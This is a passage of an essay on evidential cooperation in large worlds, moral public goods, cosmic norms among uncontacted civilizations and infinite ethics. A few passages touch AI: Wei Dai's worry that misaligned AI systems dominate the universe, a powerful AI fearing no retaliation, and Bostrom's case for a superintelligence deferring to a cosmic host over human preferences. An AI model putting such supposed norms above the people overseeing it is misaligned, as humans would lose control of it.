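A defender of ECL can add that the correlation depends on what the agents are choosing. A suffering reducer and an art lover face much the same question when each is deciding whether to adopt a general policy of serving all cooperators' values, but the details of their values matter more when each is deciding about one donation. So r might be higher for agents who can adopt a policy and keep to it than for a donor who reconsiders every time she gives.

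Both sides rely on intuitions about minds that nobody has observed. If DiGiovanni is even roughly right, the donor has no reason to weigh all cooperators' values impartially, since that requires r to be close to 1. Favours that require very little sacrifice are harder to rule out. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, an A-agent who gives 1% of them to B achieves 78% of what she would achieve for B by giving everything, and loses only about 0.05% of what she could have achieved for A. Such a favour is worthwhile if r is above about 0.0006, but the donor would still need to find one in real life.

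### Not knowing what distant agents want

Even if many agents with other values make decisions that correlate with the donor's, she can't ask them what those values are. Oesterheld raises this problem himself. Nobody knows whether cooperators elsewhere would want people on Earth to support or oppose mass surveillance, abortion or the death penalty. A critic could conclude that we should act only on our own values, since we will never know how common any others are.

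Buhler argues that the donor needs to know the values of the particular agents whose decisions are linked to hers, and that even a complete survey of every cooperator's values would not tell her this. Any linked agents whose values differ from hers must have come to reason as she does by some unusual route, and she has no reason to think they are typical of cooperators in general. He thinks she should assume by default that ECL makes no practical difference, and he finds no argument strong enough to overturn that assumption. If she acts on a poor guess about the linked agents' values, she will probably make the sacrifice that cooperation requires and gain nothing in return.

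The line of people passing on $5 suggests a partial reply. The donor doesn't have to help the same agents whose choices she learns about. If the agents linked to her adopt a policy of helping cooperators in general, she can benefit even if those agents are unrepresentative, provided her own values are common enough for the policy to cover. But she and those agents still need to know what would help cooperators in general.

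Mistakes can make this much harder. Suppose agents who try to help others have a 60% chance of succeeding and a 40% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. On average, they achieve only a fifth of the good they intend. With r at 0.1, a favour would be worth doing only if its intended benefit were more than fifty times what the helper gives up. If helping and harming were equally likely, no favour would be worth doing.

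Not knowing what distant agents value matters less on some questions than on others. Where cooperators' values are evenly divided, Oesterheld thinks the two sides should cancel out. He quotes Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control could each redirect some of their funding to something they both support. A donor who can't tell which side distant agents favour can likewise stay out of the dispute and look for goods that nearly everyone values.

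Oesterheld also thinks that studying biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about what distant agents value. Finnveden expects future civilizations to know far more about this than people do now, which would be a reason to leave most of the cooperation to them. Buhler doubts that anyone will be able to predict the values of the agents linked to them easily enough to make the effort worthwhile.

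## How partly selfish people could end up funding what everyone values

A donor who doesn't know what distant agents want can look for goods that nearly everyone values. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor argue in Forethought's essay on moral public goods that such goods may also attract people who care mostly about themselves. In their main example, owners of distant galaxies could end up spending everything on something they all value only slightly, although none of them started out impartial.

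### Goods that nobody will buy alone

The economist Milton Friedman described the underlying problem sixty years earlier in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He observed that poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal one. Friedman distrusted most government programmes, but he accepted that this problem justified the state in guaranteeing everyone a minimum standard of living.

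*Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) illustrates the problem with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined, so one peasant's welfare matters a millionth as much to him as his own. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, so by the noble's own values, giving a dollar away is worth a hundredth of keeping it. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to the peasants, they receive $1,000, which each noble values ten times as much as the dollar he loses, so he should vote for the tax even though he should refuse to donate.

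In this kingdom, poverty relief is a *moral public good*. Many people want it for moral reasons and all of them benefit no matter who pays, but nobody values it enough to fund it alone. Forethought's other examples include art, scientific research, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk, though people often benefit personally from these too. Some ordinary public goods can be funded by charging their users, as harbours may once have done for lighthouses by charging the ships that came into port. But when poverty falls, nobody can withhold that benefit from people who wanted it to fall but didn't pay.

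### A million owners of galaxies

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself, an *idiosyncratic good* that only she values, or with a *consensus good* that all the owners value, such as civilizations of happy people. She values simulations of herself 1,000 times as much as the same quantity of the consensus good. Both values are linear, which means that doubling the quantity of either good doubles its value to her.

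Suppose each owner assigns a value of 1 to one galaxy full of her own simulations. If the owners act separately, they all buy simulations and each gets 1. If they all fund the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, for a total of 1,000. Every owner is then a thousand times better off by her own standards without having become less selfish.

Most trades between people with different values can't achieve gains this large when values are linear. An owner who wants pleasure and an owner who wants freedom might agree to create societies that are both very happy and very free. Even if those societies were almost ideal for both, each owner would at best double what she had. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred owners to find one kind of society that suited all their values almost perfectly.

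The obstacle is *free riding*, which means enjoying a shared good without contributing to it. If 999,999 owners fund the shared good and one keeps her galaxy for simulations, she gets 999.999 from their contributions and 1 from her simulations, for a total of 1,000.999. She would get only 1,000 if she contributed too. Whatever the others do, she gains 1 and loses 0.001 by keeping her galaxy. If all the owners reason this way, each ends up with 1.

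Forethought's other example has ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g,

where x is her spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is her spending on simulations of herself, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler with all the money | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
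| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone with $10,000 who acts alone gets 0.025 units of utility from a dollar spent on simulations and one five-billionth as much from a dollar given to the shared good. She spends $400 on basics, the point at which another dollar of them would be worth less than 0.025, and the rest on simulations. When everyone acts together, the shared good receives ten billion dollars for each dollar she gives, which is worth 0.05 to her. She therefore spends only $100 on basics and gives away the other $9,900. Her utility rises from 260 to 505.

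With these values, a group needs at least five billion members before the shared good is worth funding. Forethought thinks people might plausibly value private goods a few thousand, a few million, or perhaps even a few billion times as much as shared ones. It therefore recommends distributing power widely, as long as people can still act together.

#### Taxes and contracts

Governments already pay for shared goods by taxing everyone, including people who don't value those goods. Social pressure is another option, but it probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people. Forethought initially hoped that people could use voluntary contracts instead, since advanced AI might make deals much easier to arrange and enforce.

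Suppose 1,000 people can sign a contract, and each of them values a dollar spent on some shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 towards the good. The 900 required payments are worth $9 to each person, so everyone who signs gains far more than she pays. But a person does even better if 900 others sign and she doesn't. Forethought calculates that if everyone signs with a probability of about 89.5%, nobody has a reason to change, but the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. Success is more likely when the gains are larger. With 100 million people who each value a dollar of the good at a tenth of a cent, a successful contract gives each signer $90,000 of value for each dollar she pays, and the chance of success is 99%.

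A contract that requires all 1,000 signatures would remove the temptation to free ride, but one stubborn person could block the contract. If technology let people edit their own values, someone could stop caring about the shared good before the organizers made their offer. The organizers would then leave her out, and the others would pay for what she originally wanted. Everyone has the same incentive to do this. Forethought has spent less time on contracts with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, and for now it considers taxes the best approach.

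### The same choice across the universe

Evidential cooperation in large worlds could solve the problem without a government or a contract. Suppose an owner's choice is evidence about what many agents beyond her light cone will choose. If she buys simulations of herself, she should expect them to buy simulations of *themselves*, which she values only if they are exact copies of her. If she funds the shared good, she should expect them to fund it too, and she values all of it. According to Forethought, cooperation makes the shared good more attractive relative to her private one by a factor of

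(correlated agents who share her consensus value) ÷ (correlated agents who share her idiosyncratic value).

She should fund the shared good if this multiplier is larger than the ratio at which she values the two goods, which is 1,000 in the galaxy example. If a billion correlated agents value the shared good and 1,000 of them are copies of her, the multiplier is a million. Funding the shared good then gives her a thousandfold gain, as a successful deal with the other owners would.

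She can no longer free ride, because she can't expect the correlated agents to contribute if she doesn't. Keeping her galaxy for simulations would be evidence that they are doing the same with theirs.

Under ECL, even a sole ruler of Earth would have a reason to fund the shared good. In the table, the ruler spends nothing on it because nobody else has money to add. But the ruler's ECL partners are elsewhere in the universe, so the distribution of power on Earth matters much less. With the table's values, the ruler should switch to funding the shared good once the multiplier exceeds five billion, and Forethought suggests it could exceed 10^30.

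The ruler would still need to accept A3, the premise that the evidence a choice gives about unreachable agents can be a reason to make it. An owner who doubts A3 might still cooperate if she hedges between decision theories, as the Evidentialist's Wager recommends. If she has 5% credence in EDT and no other agent shares her private values, she needs a multiplier of about 20,000 instead of 1,000. She must also value the shared good wherever it exists.

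#### How large the multiplier is

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about the size of the multiplier because they disagree about how closely an agent's way of making decisions is tied to its private values. DiGiovanni and Oesterheld disagree about much the same question.

The simple ratio gives every correlated agent equal weight, but a more exact version weights each agent by how strongly its choice correlates with the owner's. Suppose that for every agent who shares her private values, a million others share only the consensus value. If her correlation with those others is a tenth as strong as with agents who share her private values, the multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × 1,000,000, or about 100,000. If it is only a ten-millionth as strong, the multiplier is 1.1 and she should keep her simulations.

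Cooperation is therefore possible here with much weaker correlations than groups A and B would need, because all the agents are funding something they want.

The multiplier can be especially large for someone whose private values concern only herself. No other agent shares them, so even a 1% correlation with each of a million agents gives a multiplier of about 10,000. Someone devoted to an ideology that is common across the universe would have a smaller multiplier, since many of the agents correlated with her would already be promoting what she wants.

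### Whether people's values have the right shape

These examples depend heavily on linear values. Forethought expects people to become so rich that they soon have all the food, shelter and luxuries they can use, and then spend the rest of their wealth on things they never tire of. People with linear values might also end up owning most resources, because they would accept riskier bargains. For example, they might trade secure resources near Earth for a larger quantity in distant regions that someone else may already occupy.

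Another, more theoretical reason is that many people think the value of doing good here shouldn't depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies. Given some standard technical assumptions, only theories on which value grows in proportion to population size meet this condition. Even someone who thinks total value has an upper limit should value small changes to an enormous universe almost in proportion to their size.

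These theoretical points support linear values for happy civilizations much better than for simulations of oneself. An owner might lose interest in more copies of herself after the first trillion, which would leave more resources for the shared good. The point about small changes is also weaker under ECL, because an owner who expects a vast number of agents to act with her may expect a large change to the universe.

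If private and shared goods both have diminishing returns, acting together still increases spending on the shared good, but distributing power widely can reduce it if people act separately. Suppose 100 people own equal shares of all resources. Each gets utility equal to the square root of her private spending plus a tenth of the square root of total spending on the shared good. In Forethought's model, they devote 0.01% of all resources to the shared good if they act separately and 50% if they act together. A single ruler with the same values devotes about 1%. The ruler spends more on it than the separate owners because extra private spending benefits one person who owns everything less than it benefits people who each own a hundredth.

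A ruler can sometimes give more to the shared good than even a group that acts together. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and each person wants exactly one for private use. The ruler keeps one and gives 999 to the shared good. A group of 100 people keeps 100 and gives 900, unless they value the shared good enough to give up their private galaxies too.

#### People who always give the same share

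The argument is harder to apply to people who give a fixed share of their income to good causes, whatever those causes achieve. Forethought thinks this is how people behave now, since they very rarely give a much larger share when they learn that charities are more effective than they thought. Someone who gives 2% would still give 2% if cooperation made each dollar a million times as effective.

One way to explain this behaviour is to model a person as two agents, one selfish and one moral, who bargain over her budget. If their values have the same mathematical form, the Nash bargaining solution divides the budget in a fixed proportion, however rich she becomes. If the moral agent has linear values and the selfish one logarithmic values, the moral share grows with her wealth. But in this model she cares about how much she contributes, not the total amount of the shared good, which Forethought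 acknowledges makes the good more like a private one.

An argument about high stakes can make someone less selfish only if her willingness to give responds to the stakes. Finnveden similarly feels that learning how large the far future could be has already roughly "maxed out" his response, leaving little room for ECL to increase it.

This is one person's introspection, but it probably applies to many donors. The donor with $100 has already heard that her money might save 200 million lives in expectation. If she still keeps most of her income, multiplying that figure by a million is unlikely to change her mind. The owner of a galaxy could react differently, because she would be giving up copies of herself rather than her rent or her children's education.

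### What people would end up funding

People can trade over shared goods only if their values partly overlap, because people who wanted exactly the same things would fund them without a deal, and people whose values had nothing in common would have nothing to fund together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that although people today largely agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, this is weak evidence of deeper agreement, because those goods are useful for many different goals. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people to get whatever they prefer can both vote for hospitals but disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy. Even then, a smaller group with a common goal could still trade among its members.

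If slight concern for a shared good can redirect nearly all spending, what people agree on matters more than how selfish they are. They might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space empty as nature reserves. In those cases, Forethought would prefer that people spend the resources on themselves, since private enjoyment has at least some value. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. If there are objective moral truths, many people may care at least a little about the best impartial use of resources, which would make it a natural candidate for the shared good.

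But people who control resources can fund a good that many of them value and still neglect other beings. Human owners might fund happy humans even if digital super-beneficiaries could get far more joy from the same resources. That compromise would be fair among the owners, but it wouldn't give equal weight to everyone's interests. Cooperation with many kinds of alien mind might favour broader goods, but the civilizations capable of it might mainly share a desire for survival, growth and knowledge, which help with almost any goal but may have no value in themselves.

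The goal of preventing suffering might be more widely shared than any positive goal. Finnveden raises this possibility for people who think that a good future has to satisfy many complicated human values, whereas suffering is enough to make a future bad. Suppose ten times as many agents share such a person's view of suffering as share her view of a good future, but the first group's choices correlate with hers only half as strongly, on average, as the second group's. ECL then multiplies the value to her of work against suffering, relative to work on good futures, by five. Finnveden says he has thought less about this than about ECL's other possible implications.

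#### Narrower coalitions and threats

People may also prefer to fund a good that only their own group values. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to her nation a hundredth as much as simulations of herself, and the universal good a ten-thousandth as much. If a billion of the world's ten billion people share her nationalism and each spends a dollar on the nation, she values the result as much as $10 million spent on simulations of herself. If everyone in the world spends a dollar on the universal good, she values that only as much as $1 million spent on the simulations, so she joins the nationalists. ECL could reverse her choice if the correlated agents who value the universal good outnumber those who value her nation by more than 100 to one.

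A coalition can also harm outsiders. In an example from Treutlein, two agents get 5 each from pursuing their private goals, and a third, who benefits from those goals, gets 15. If the pair switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. An arrangement that gives them 6, 6 and 17 would leave all three better off than when they started, but the pair would do better by leaving it and getting 8 each.

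Shared values also create a single target for threats. Someone who wants concessions from a million owners with different private projects has to threaten each project separately, but one threat against something they all value can affect everyone. Forethought doesn't think this would leave the owners worse off overall by their own standards. It could still be bad for people who care mainly about preventing terrible outcomes, because they would bear the risk of threats against their values and benefit less from cooperation. Agents who can't communicate can't make explicit threats, and Treutlein thinks it plausible that threats matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, though he leaves the question open.

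## Whether moral norms could arise among civilizations without contact

Agents who practise evidential cooperation in large worlds serve one another's goals, so they need some idea of what those goals are. Several writers think distant agents could also share rules of conduct, such as not settling another civilization's territory without asking. *Cosmic norms* are rules of this kind that advanced civilizations might share, because they are in contact or because each can work out what the others would accept. If such norms exist and protect everyone, even a selfish civilization could have a reason to treat strangers well.

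Following a norm requires less knowledge of particular partners than bargaining does. To trade with an art lover in an unreachable galaxy, the donor would have to know what she wants and how she makes decisions, and would have to learn the same about each new partner. A million civilizations could form about 500 billion such pairs. To follow a norm, the donor only has to work out which rule reasoners in general would endorse on reflection, and a single rule could cover all the pairs. But very different minds would each have to arrive at that rule, which a bargain between two parties doesn't require.

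### Drescher's route to the golden rule

The computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to ground something like the golden rule in decision theory in his book *Good and Real* (2006). In a later talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he supposes that physics is deterministic, so that the state of the universe a billion years ago settled whether his right hand is up now. If he raises his hand, the universe was then in a state that leads to a raised hand, and if he lowers it, the universe was in some other state. He can't change or cause the past state, but he argues that he has as much choice about which state it was as he has about his hand. He concludes that it can make sense to act for the sake of something the act does not cause.

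He applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays $99 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $100 while the other player gets nothing. Like Hofstadter, he concludes that players who are both sure to find the correct answer should cooperate. With these payoffs the players don't need to be very alike, because under EDT cooperating is better if it makes the other player's cooperation just over one percentage point more likely, compared with 33 points in the donor's game against her copy.

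Drescher then separates the person one helps from the person whose help one wants. A traveller who helps a stranded stranger may never meet him again, but her choice mirrors that of whoever might one day find her stranded. Oesterheld's line of people passing on $5 has the same structure. Drescher thinks the traveller should help even if someone has already rescued her and she will never need rescuing again. He compares this with a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the predictor puts a million in the other only if he predicts that the player would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. Drescher would leave the $1,000, because a person who would take both would never have seen the million there. Ordinary EDT recommends taking both, since the player already knows what the boxes hold, so Drescher's argument for helping after being rescued needs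 something like an updateless theory.

The result resembles the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would like others to treat them in similar situations. But the argument assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is, and Drescher knew of no satisfactory account of people who are less rational. The words "in similar situations" also restrict who benefits. They include the stranded person, whose situation the traveller could have been in, but exclude animals such as hens.

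### How an argument can replace a simulation

In many stories about acausal trade, two civilizations simulate each other, so each simulation must contain another, and neither can finish until the other does. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that the civilizations could reach agreement with less computation by writing proofs or informal arguments about each other. An argument can refer to itself in a single line, which avoids the endless nesting.

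His example of such an argument is Payor's lemma, a result in logic by James Payor. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* applies it to a group of people. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let □x mean that the group can prove x. The group is *trustworthy* if □x → x, that is, if it really will cooperate whenever it can prove that it will. The lemma is then:

If □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

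If we can prove that the group will cooperate as long as it can prove its own trustworthiness, then we can prove that it will cooperate. The proof has six steps.

1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because a group can only fail the test of trustworthiness by not cooperating.
2. A proof that the group cooperates would therefore give it a proof that it is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, a proof that it is trustworthy is enough to make it cooperate.
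4. From steps 2 and 3, a proof that the group cooperates is enough to make it cooperate, which means that it is trustworthy.
5. The group can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that it is trustworthy.
6. By step 3, the group cooperates.

The reasoning ends after six steps even though it concerns a group reasoning about itself, and no member has to simulate another. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, this approach is roughly three times as efficient as earlier ones, measured by proof length or complexity.

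Payor's lemma is less help to civilizations that have never met. Step 3 works only if someone can prove that the group's members make decisions in the way it assumes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that can cooperate without being identical and never cooperate with a program that defects, but each program can read the other's source code. Civilizations without contact would have to rely on probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* finds the lemma more promising for this than the older method, in which small differences between the parties' systems of proof can prevent cooperation. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a version for uncertain reasoners, but its author had not yet confirmed that the assumptions are reasonable.

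The lemma also works equally well for any norm. The same six steps are valid whether x means that everyone respects everyone else's borders or that everyone wears a hat, so the case for a particular norm has to rest on something other than the lemma.

### Consent and boundaries

Critch thinks humanity has long done something similar in moral philosophy, by asking what beings who reflect on how to behave would decide. He expects the answers to include respect for boundaries. A boundary partly shields what is inside it from outside causes, and his examples are cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls, divisions between social groups and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

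Many people feel that a rule against entering someone's home without permission is more important than one about keeping up with fashion, and Critch attributes the difference to the boundary. Beings need boundaries to exist and function, and any observer can notice them, so each civilization can expect others to think of the same rule against crossing them without consent. Aliens should therefore get our consent before they visit Earth. Civilizations that could never travel here should also get our consent before copies of them, or of their ideas, take over our region.

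Critch doesn't claim that these norms are irresistible, since humans often treat one another badly. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey the norms automatically, so he doesn't regard them as a solution to existential risk. But he doubts that cosmic norms would forbid a species to survive, because most existing species want to go on existing and would oppose such a rule. He leaves the detailed argument about boundaries for another time.

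Wei Dai, who proposed an early updateless decision theory, asked why civilizations would settle for norms when each could work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function, and merge it with everyone else's. Norms and a merged utility function can lead to different outcomes. Suppose an asteroid belt is worth 3 units of utility to its owner and 10 to a neighbour. Under a norm of consent, the neighbour needs the owner's permission to take it, but if both civilizations maximize the sum of their utilities, the neighbour takes it without asking.

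Critch replied that merging goals requires civilizations to open their boundaries, which is risky. They would have to choose between adding and multiplying their utilities, and decide how to treat a member that had deliberately exaggerated its preferences to gain more from the merger, so they would need norms before they could merge. This is a good argument that they need rules for negotiating, but it doesn't show that rules about homes and borders would still apply after the merger.

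Dai also objects that most members of the "acausal economy" might be AI systems with goals their makers never intended, since he thinks humanity is at high risk from AI and sees no reason to believe our situation is unusual. It would be even harder to predict what such systems would endorse. They might still endorse some boundaries, because an AI filling its galaxy with a single product would have reason to keep its neighbours out. But a rule protecting the galaxy's border would not protect the people inside it, and the AI might gain nothing from a rule that did.

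Humans also respect each other's boundaries in large part because they fear ordinary retaliation. A burglar has to fear the householder and the police, but a sufficiently powerful AI might have nothing to fear from anyone on Earth. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* extends this point to acausal cooperation, arguing that the more powerful a being is, the less it needs help or mercy from others. Even a very powerful being may be unsure how its power compares with others', which gives it some reason to cooperate, but the commenter sees no reason to expect this uncertainty to exactly offset its reduced need for others' help or mercy.

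### Bostrom's cosmic host

*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022) bases its account of cosmic norms on a theory of what morality is. Bostrom suggests that a community's moral norms are roughly the patterns of praise and blame it would show after correcting its obvious mistakes. Communities exist inside larger ones, as a profession does inside a country, and each can have its own norms. The widest norms would be those of the *cosmic host*, his name for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos.

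A later draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024), argues that a host probably exists because there are several ways one could. If the universe or multiverse is as large as ECL requires, it probably contains many advanced civilizations. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it belongs to the host. A god would also qualify, and so might a superintelligence that humanity builds. These possibilities give much more reason to think that powerful beings exist than to think that they agree with one another. Bostrom accepts that the host's members could be anything from fully united to openly in conflict.

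He describes several ways civilizations might come to agree on norms. Those that meet could develop norms as people do. Those that never meet might end up with similar values, perhaps because advanced technology pushes societies in the same direction, or because AI systems that depart from their makers' intentions tend to do so in the same way. They might also coordinate by predicting one another's choices. The host could influence places it cannot reach by making its actions in places it can reach depend on how it expects the inhabitants of the unreachable places to behave. If those inhabitants care about what happens where the host can act, they have a reason to consider what it wants.

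This gives humanity a *prudential* reason to respect cosmic norms, because what happens to us or to things we care about may depend on whether we do. If we will never meet the host, this reason requires A3 (the premise that evidence about unreachable agents can count in favour of an act) or a similar premise.

Bostrom also gives three kinds of moral reason, which can appeal to people who reject acausal reasoning. A *constitutive* reason applies if cosmic norms, perhaps in an idealized form, are part of what morality is. A *derivative* reason applies if morality has some other basis but still requires us to respect others' rules. He compares humanity to a train passenger whose companions all want the window open, a guest in a house with odd rules, and an immigrant who could break a mildly harmful law without anyone noticing. An *epistemic* reason applies if moral truths don't depend on anyone's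 agreement, because beings who know vastly more than we do about nearly everything else may also know more about morality.

The derivative reason is weaker for a host outside our light cone than for the people on the train. The passengers have to breathe the air in the compartment, but nothing we do here affects such a host, so this reason supports deference only if the host's members care about our region from afar. The epistemic reason supports deferring to the host's moral opinions, but the host's norms might be a compromise between its members' interests. Similarly, an outsider who reads a treaty between two empires learns what each could get from the other rather than what either thinks is right.

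Bostrom concludes that humanity has reason to make any superintelligence it builds a "good cosmic citizen", which respects the host's norms and cooperates broadly without insisting on human preferences whatever the consequences. Such a system would first have to find out what the norms are.

### The weakest link

In March 2026 a critique on the LessWrong forum, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, set out Bostrom's assumptions in order, with each depending on the ones before it. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some recognizable sense. Some of them must be able to coordinate over vast distances, perhaps acausally, and must have stable preferences about what happens on a cosmic scale. Some of those preferences must bind us morally or give us a prudential reason to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five assumptions were 70% likely given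 the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%.

According to the critique, alien minds may not be rational in the way the argument needs. Octopuses and slime moulds behave intelligently without reasoning as humans do, and the astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution doesn't generally tend towards human-like intelligence. This may not matter much if the universe is large enough, because the host needs only some civilizations that reason about others, even if most minds don't.

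The assumption about preferences is open to a similar doubt. Advanced civilizations might hide from rivals, lose interest in everything outside their borders, or go dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. Again, the host's argument requires only that some civilizations care about distant places. But according to the critique, if those civilizations are a small minority, there is less reason to think their norms bind everyone else.

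Coordination seems the weakest step for civilizations that never meet. Even civilizations in contact would struggle to negotiate across a galaxy, because messages travel no faster than light. Without contact, coordination depends on how well very different minds can predict one another or how strongly their choices correlate, so DiGiovanni's and Buhler's doubts about ECL apply here too. If coordination fails, the many powerful beings in the universe may share no norms.

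Civilizations in contact could agree on norms more easily, but they might adopt arbitrary conventions that outsiders could not discover by reasoning. No visitor, however intelligent, could deduce from first principles which side of the road a country drives on. Norms would be harder to establish among civilizations that have never had contact, because each would have to find them by reasoning alone, but a superintelligence on Earth could then perhaps find them too.

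The critique also reports early tests in which language models could favour human welfare, less suffering or the host's wishes in 30 fictional dilemmas. GPT-5.1 generally favoured reducing suffering and Claude Opus 4.5 favoured humans. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to move towards the host's wishes with instructions that put the chance of the host existing at 90%. These differences may simply come from training, so they are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would conclude, but they count slightly against the idea that AI systems would all find the same norms unprompted.

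### Beings with nothing to offer

Even if cosmic norms exist, they may fall short of impartial concern as ECL does, by leaving out moral patients who can't take part in the reasoning, such as hens, infants and simple digital minds.

Contract theories of morality have the same difficulty. If moral rules are the ones that people would accept for mutual advantage, nobody has to make concessions to a being that can neither help nor harm them. Some theorists respond by changing the terms of the agreement, as John Rawls does with his "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy in society. This protects people who turn out to be poor or weak, but it protects hens only if the people choosing must consider that they might turn out to be hens. Whoever designs the veil therefore has to judge which beings matter before anyone chooses the rules.

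With acausal norms, uncertainty about power partly substitutes for the veil of ignorance by giving civilizations a reason to spare weaker ones. Suppose a civilization would lose 1 unit of value by sparing a weaker one and gain 100 if a stronger one spared it. It thinks there is a 10% chance of meeting a stronger civilization, and that its own mercy makes that civilization 20 percentage points more likely to be merciful. The expected gain from mercy is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, twice the loss. If a more powerful civilization puts the chance of meeting a stronger one at 1%, the expected gain is only 0.2, which is less than the loss. An agent who reasons as Drescher does might be merciful anyway, but otherwise the incentive is weakest for the civilizations that can do the most harm.

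Bostrom applies similar reasoning to insects. He thinks one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into the house is to "play C with the great unknown", where C stands for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. If some beings are as far above us as we are above bees, our kindness to bees may be evidence of their kindness to us.

But those beings might use a different rule, such as sparing everyone who can reason about norms. That rule protects every agent who takes part in the reasoning and requires them to give up less than a rule that also covers bees. As in ECL, cooperators risk nothing by excluding those who never cooperate. The best argument for protecting bees is that we don't know where stronger beings would draw the line. If a superintelligence might see little difference between human thought and a bee's, people have some reason to include bees.

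Critch's norm of respect for boundaries doesn't settle who counts either. A bacterium's membrane is a boundary, but nobody asks for the bacterium's consent. A digital mind may have no clear boundary of its own, because it runs on a computer that belongs to someone else. If the owner mistreats it, a rule requiring outsiders to get the owner's consent before intervening would protect the owner.

Bostrom acknowledges that the powerful may shape norms to suit themselves, but says norms protecting the weak can still arise. This can happen, for instance, when an elite group seeks the wider population's support against its rivals, or when people extend their concern about their own suffering to everyone who can suffer. Powerful agents who care about the weak can also use their influence and resources to help them, and he thinks a higher morality might require such care. Apart from this last possibility,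 beings with no power depend on what more powerful agents want or find useful.

Norms that reflect influence could differ greatly from impartial ones. Suppose animals and simple digital minds have 90% of all the interests at stake, but the agents who care about them have only 2% of the influence over cosmic norms. Impartial norms would give those beings 90% of the weight, while norms that reflected influence would give them about 2%. Bostrom hopes that a modest amount of concern would be enough to help all lesser beings. He may be right, since 2% of a galaxy's resources could support an enormous number of happy hens, but that concern might not stop the agents with the other 98% from running factory farms.

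### Whether an expected return is a moral reason

A civilization that spares the weak only because it fears the strong is acting well, but not really out of concern for the weak. Bostrom suggests that morality may require people to internalize its norms, in which case someone who obeys them only to avoid punishment has a moral defect. He also thinks that people who first value a practice because it reliably brings rewards may come to value it for its own sake. Self-interest could therefore lead to real concern for the weak, though this doesn't explain why people should care about them.

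Suppose the donor rescues a bee, then learns for certain that no being more powerful than humans exists anywhere. She still has a reason to rescue the next bee if she helped the first because it might suffer, but not if her only reason was the hope that stronger beings would spare her.

The return can also be a benefit to others. A donor who wants to reduce suffering everywhere might follow a cosmic norm because her compliance is evidence that distant civilizations comply too, which would mean less suffering there. She then has a moral reason to follow the norm, much as a doctor has a moral reason to follow hospital rules that keep patients safe, but that reason comes from her concern for those who suffer, and the norm is a means of helping them. She must already accept M1, the premise that equal interests deserve equal weight, for the norm to serve an impartial purpose.

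If cosmic norms are part of what morality is, a norm could be morally binding whatever she already cares about. But if those norms let the powerful treat hens however they liked, cruelty to hens would seem permissible. Bostrom considers a similar problem about a society whose norm is "might makes right". He suggests that its members could say this truly in their own language, while our word "wrong" would still apply to their treatment of the powerless, because our norms fix its meaning. The same reasoning would let us still call cruelty to hens wrong, whatever the cosmic host had agreed. It would also weaken the constitutive reason for deferring to the host, since norms that permitted such cruelty would not be part of what *we* mean by morality.

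## What an infinite or simulated universe does to the argument

Evidential cooperation and cosmic norms both require vast numbers of agents beyond our reach (A1). A universe large enough to contain them may be infinite. The donor's $100 was supposed to save 200 million lives in expectation, but if infinitely many happy people already exist, 200 million more would not change the longtermist sum. A large universe could also contain civilizations that simulate people like her, and most of those simulations may have no far future to improve.

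### Adding to an infinite total

Bostrom's 2011 paper "Infinite Ethics" describes the first problem. An infinite universe in which life arises by chance would contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones. Adding a finite amount to an infinite quantity leaves it unchanged, so on the total view, saving a child or even a whole galaxy would not make the world better. Bostrom called this *infinitarian paralysis*. Even a small probability that the universe is infinite makes the expected total infinite or undefined, whichever charity a donor chooses.

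The obvious reply is that saving the child is better for the child and worse for nobody. The *Pareto principle* says that such a change always improves the world. But it conflicts with *anonymity*, a natural way of treating everyone alike, which says that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose infinitely many people are healthy and infinitely many are sick, and the donor cures one of them. Both groups are still infinite, so anonymity implies that she has not made the world better.

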